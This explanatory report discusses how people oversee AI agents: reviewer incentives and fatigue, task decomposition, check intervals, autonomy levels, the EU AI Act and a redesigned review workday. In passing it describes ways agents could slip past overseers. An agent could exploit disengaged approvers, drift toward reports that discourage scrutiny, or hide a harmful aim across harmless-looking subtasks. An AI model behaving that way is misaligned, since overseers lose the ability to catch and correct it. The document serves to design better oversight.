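An experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports part of the incentive argument. People checking facts online made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, and a desire to save effort would not explain that.

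People also check because they consider it their job. Some graders in the workshops on AI marking said they would have finished checking in their free time. The Wharton article claims that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements. The breast-screening experts are a possible counterexample, since they maintained their detection rate even though more than 99% of the women had no cancer. Their training and the second expert who examined the same mammograms may also have helped.

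The formula can easily include a sense of duty. If the reviewer values doing a check properly at $0.40 for its own sake, the bonus only has to cover the remaining $0.10, so it falls from $125 to $25. If the reviewer values doing the check properly at $0.50 or more, no bonus is needed.

A fixed bonus is worth less as errors become rarer, but a reviewer's sense of duty to do each check properly need not weaken. Oversight of very reliable agents may therefore depend more on duty than on bonuses. This holds only while reviewers believe the checks matter, and the tutors who reviewed a learning assistant kept doubting that their work mattered.

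## Proposed task structures and legal duties

Bonuses and a sense of duty don't help reviewers if an agent's work reaches them in a form that nobody could check in the time available. Several recent proposals therefore focus on the agent's assignment, specifying what the agent will hand over and when before it starts work.

### Dividing an assignment so that someone can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a delegator should hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep dividing it until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test.

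The task "Move the customer records to a new database" is hard to check. "Export the records to a file" is easier, because the number of records in the file must match the number in the database. "Convert the file" can be checked with a similar count and a comparison of 50 randomly chosen records.

Even when every piece has been checked, someone still has to examine the assembled result. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that someone with a harmful aim could split the work into harmless-looking tasks, so that the aim appears only when the results are combined.

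Some work also can't be checked easily, however small the pieces. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) notes that software is unusual because programs can test it and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment, and a long-range plan can't be compared with a known right answer. Dividing such work into smaller pieces makes it easier to read, but a person still has to read it.

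Checks take time too, so the smallest possible piece is rarely the best one. Suppose a person checks an agent's work after every k steps, and each check takes r minutes. Each step has a probability p of containing a fault that spoils everything up to the next check, and each spoiled step takes s minutes to put right. A fault spoils half the piece on average, so the person spends about

r/k + p × s × k/2

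minutes per step. This is lowest when

k = √(2r / (p × s)).

If a check takes 6 minutes, 1% of steps contain a fault and each spoiled step takes 3 minutes to repair, checking every 20 steps minimizes the total time spent on checks and repairs, at 0.6 minutes per step. Checking every 5 steps or every 80 would take about twice as long. If faults became four times rarer, the best interval would only double, to 40 steps. The formula assumes that every check finds the fault and that someone can repair the damage, so it does not apply to irreversible steps.

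**Irreversible steps** need a check beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues would let software retry a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but stop the agent or call a person if the task is irreversible and important. A company can also make some steps reversible, for example by keeping "deleted" records for a week, which removes the need for an immediate decision.

**Limits** work best when software enforces them. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work they would grant only the access the task needs, and only while the task lasts. An agent that passes part of its work to another would pass on only the access needed for that part. The agent converting the customer records could then read the exported copy but would have no access to the original. A written instruction to leave the original alone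 would depend on someone noticing a breach.

**A plan agreed beforehand** gives the overseer something to compare the agent's actions with. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so the company should not rely on the overseer remembering to check. Software could stop the agent when it uses a tool or folder that the plan does not mention. The overseer would then see departures from the plan instead of every action.

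Tomašev and colleagues also warn that too many requests lead people to approve them by habit. They want systems to let routine work through and require more thought from the overseer when a case is important or uncertain. However, someone or something has to recognise the uncertain cases, and they acknowledge that AI models are often confident when wrong. A rule based on what an action can damage would be cruder but would not depend on the agent's confidence.

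Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of agents one person can oversee. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how large this span can be before an expert gets too tired or makes too many errors. They expect the answer to vary with the task and give no number. Their proposed framework draws on research into organisations, and they report no experiment on it.

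### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each a different arrangement between a person and an agent. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as separate from capability and shows how the same agent could do the same research task at all five levels.

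The table summarises the roles. The demands on attention are mostly an inference, since Feng and colleagues discuss attention only briefly.

| Person's role | Division of work | How the person can intervene | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and the agent helps on request | Accepts or ignores each suggestion | Steady, but directed at the person's own work |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts | Edits the plan or takes over a part | Moving between their own work and the agent's |
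| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes | Recalling the state of the work whenever the agent asks |
| Approver | The agent asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Allows or refuses, and supplies what is missing | Separate judgements, often with little context |
| Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the log and can use an emergency off-switch | Long watching for a rare reason to act |

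The hypothetical reviewer is an approver, but handling 400 requests a day is a poor version of the role. Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions because the agent makes those decisions itself, but this reviewer is still making them. They also ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and how a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved, but leave both questions open.

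Mitchell and colleagues object that schemes of this kind, including this one, overlook what each change of role demands of the person. An approver has to judge like an expert, remember the plan and foresee the consequences without having followed the work. Giving an agent more autonomy therefore leaves the person with fewer decisions but can make each one harder.

A company can change the reviewer's role during an assignment. In the database move, the reviewer could be a collaborator during planning, an observer during the conversion and an approver before the deletion. This would add variety to the work, and the reviewer would know the plan's purpose when deciding whether to approve the deletion.

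*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Evaluators would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. A change of tools or setting would require a new certificate.

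Such a test would measure how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, but not whether the person giving that help notices harm. An agent could pass even if the approver accepted everything, so the test for a certificate meant to support oversight should include seeded errors.

### Changing the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues collect proposals for the software and the organisation around it. They take most from earlier research and mark a few as their own, but they do not test the collection.

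**Pauses for reasoning** make people think at the moment of decision. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose when to see it. Before a high-stakes approval, the screen could prompt them to state what evidence would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which such measures reduced over-reliance on an AI's advice, although people may like such systems less. If all 400 requests came with a question, reviewers would soon answer without thinking. Ten questions a day, on the requests that could do the most damage, would be more likely to get considered answers.

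**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Several people could share long or high-stakes runs in shifts. But every handover loses some context, and a person taking over halfway through a run needs time to learn what has happened, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

**Practice without AI** is meant to preserve the skill reviewers need to check an AI's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares it to pilots flying without the autopilot and argues that employers should require it rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. The laboratory experiments on returning to manual work give some support for such practice, but do not show how much a reviewer would need.

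**Role assignment** means choosing overseers who know the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues would also choose overseers who don't benefit from approving, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. Independent approval would usually require a second person, because whoever gives an agent its task now usually approves its actions too. A company could require this only for irreversible actions, where the second person's time is a small burden compared with the possible damage.

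**Measures of declining attention** include the changes in review time and disagreement described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. They would also track whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Reports could change in this way if developers train agents on records of what people approved, because approvals from tired reviewers would reward reports that discourage close reading.

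Reviewers who miss a seeded error could be given a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy a measure instead of doing the job. Seeded errors are less prone to this problem, but using them to set bonuses, as Yin and colleagues propose, would give reviewers more reason to learn to recognise them.

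Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and seeded errors have an advantage over training overseers to monitor themselves, because these measures do not depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues support this, since some people had not noticed when they stopped checking.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent has to be given authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is only partly convincing, because much of their evidence of mental decline comes from self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, and no long-term study has followed people who oversee agents. But adaptation may not help, because people can adapt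 by approving more automatically.

Another objection is that **better tools** will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but point out that explanations can be wrong and can steer people towards the agent's view. Better tools also can't shorten a working day. User tests support their position, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display saved time without helping people catch more wrong answers.

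The most serious objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that a flexible system used by people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can fix the problem if the people giving feedback are tired.

Safer agents could reduce total harm even if oversight got worse. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the 2 harmful requests a day, so 1 gets through. If agents made a tenth as many harmful requests and the reviewer, paying less attention, caught only a tenth of them, about 0.18 a day would get through. The company would be better off on average, but the reviewer would miss 90% of the remaining harmful requests, which matters most if those rare failures are severe.

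### Responsibility without control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system, protecting the system and the organisation behind it as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Tomašev and colleagues, citing her 2019 paper, apply the term to experts who have no meaningful control over the outcome and are there only to take the liability.

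The reviewer with 72 seconds and one line of code comes close to this. If an approved command destroys a database, the log records the reviewer's name but not the length of the queue. One question that helps distinguish negligence from a lack of control is whether a careful person in the same position would probably have stopped the command.

The operator could probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe by watching the road, but Uber's own decisions had contributed to it, and prosecutors charged only her. The idea of a moral crumple zone is useful here even though she was at fault, because it draws attention to how closely her share of the blame matched her share of the control.

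Blame becomes harder to place when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything done further along or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

Under the first option, a company or insurer must accept responsibility. The second adds another approval request. If the person who receives it cannot see what the other agents have done, the firebreak shifts the blame to that person without giving them any control.

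### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category defined mainly by what a system is used for. An AI that marks students' tests would probably qualify, but an agent that edits ordinary company software probably would not. The hypothetical company may therefore have no duties to its reviewer under the Act's oversight articles.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does.

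Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers may organise their own resources as they choose to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

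The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text and a short summary. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more detailed but does not bind other countries.

The duties cover the overseer's **authority** most clearly, because Article 26 names it. They cover **time** and **workload** only through interpretation. A court or regulator could decide that 72 seconds per request is not "necessary support", or is too little for effective oversight. But neither article sets a maximum number of cases or session length, unlike the European rules for airport screeners. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for stating what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether they realistically can.

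The division between the two articles adds to the problem because the provider designs the stop button and the screen but does not decide how many people the deployer employs. A provider could partly address this by setting a maximum workload in its instructions, which deployers have to follow.

Skill is another weak point. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so. The Act separately requires AI literacy, but Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Digital Omnibus softened this requirement.

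Employment law may be a more direct way to limit workload. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows EU countries to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and permits collective agreements that do the same. A union could therefore negotiate a limit on requests per hour without waiting for the AI Act to require one.

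### The 400-request day, redesigned

A company could apply these proposals to the reviewer's day without waiting for a legal duty. In the version below, software allows about 300 reversible, low-risk requests within fixed limits. The reviewer receives the other 100, grouped into about 20 whole assignments. One hundred is close to the best number under the invented curves for a tiring reviewer. Each assignment shows its goal, plan and results so far. The company also seeds 5 errors.

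| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 105 requests, in six sessions of 35 minutes | 210 |
| A ten-minute break after each session | 60 |
| Agreeing plans and limits for coming assignments | 90 |
| Checking a sample of the requests that software allowed | 60 |
| Doing some of the agents' work without an agent | 30 |
| Going through missed errors and doubtful cases with a colleague | 30 |

The reviewer now has two minutes for each request instead of 72 seconds. If understanding a request takes one minute, they are busy for half of each session, a little more than the airport screeners were. The session length is close to the 32 minutes that screeners considered ideal. With 5 seeded errors a day, the company would need about ten working days to estimate an 85% catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

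The next table gives the evidence and the cost for each part. "Other fields" includes laboratory tasks that did not involve overseeing AI.

| Element | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Tested with AI overseers: Yan's shorter queue brought no clear gain | Some harmful requests go ahead unseen |
| Whole cases | Partly tested with AI overseers: in Hossain and colleagues' test, people who saw the context refused more unsafe requests | About twice the time per request |
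| Mixed work | Tested only in other fields | Fewer hours of review |
| Breaks | Tested only in other fields | An hour of pay, and agents that wait |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Tested with AI overseers as a measure, but mainly in other fields as a remedy | About 25 minutes of preparation a day, and some loss of trust |
| Practice without an agent | Tested only in other fields | Half an hour of slower work |
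| A named person who can stop the agents | No known test of this element by itself | Unnecessary stops that delay several teams |

The filter is the riskiest part. Under the same invented curves, the 300 requests that skip review would include about one harmful request every four days. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of these requests would find a harmful one only about every seven or eight weeks, even if they always recognised it. Reviewers can use the sample to detect whether the filter has begun to let through a common kind of mistake, but most of the protection has to come from strict limits on the damage that unreviewed actions can do.

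If the company does not trust its filter, it can have people review all 400 requests under the new conditions, which would take four reviewers instead of one. The old arrangement needed only one reviewer because it allowed only 60% as much time for each request and no time for breaks, planning or practice.

The reviewer should be able to pause one agent, one assignment or all the agents without asking the team that wants the work finished. A mistaken stop disrupts less work if it is limited to one agent or assignment, so the reviewer has less reason to hesitate. A stop should also cut off the access of any other agents working on the same assignment. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software do this automatically.

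The reviewer should also control the queue. If 160 requests arrive on a busy day, the reviewer must be able to make the extra 60 wait or call in a colleague. If another manager can insist that all 160 are cleared by five o'clock, the reviewer will be held responsible for decisions they had no time to make, and will become a moral crumple zone even though the job is better in other ways.
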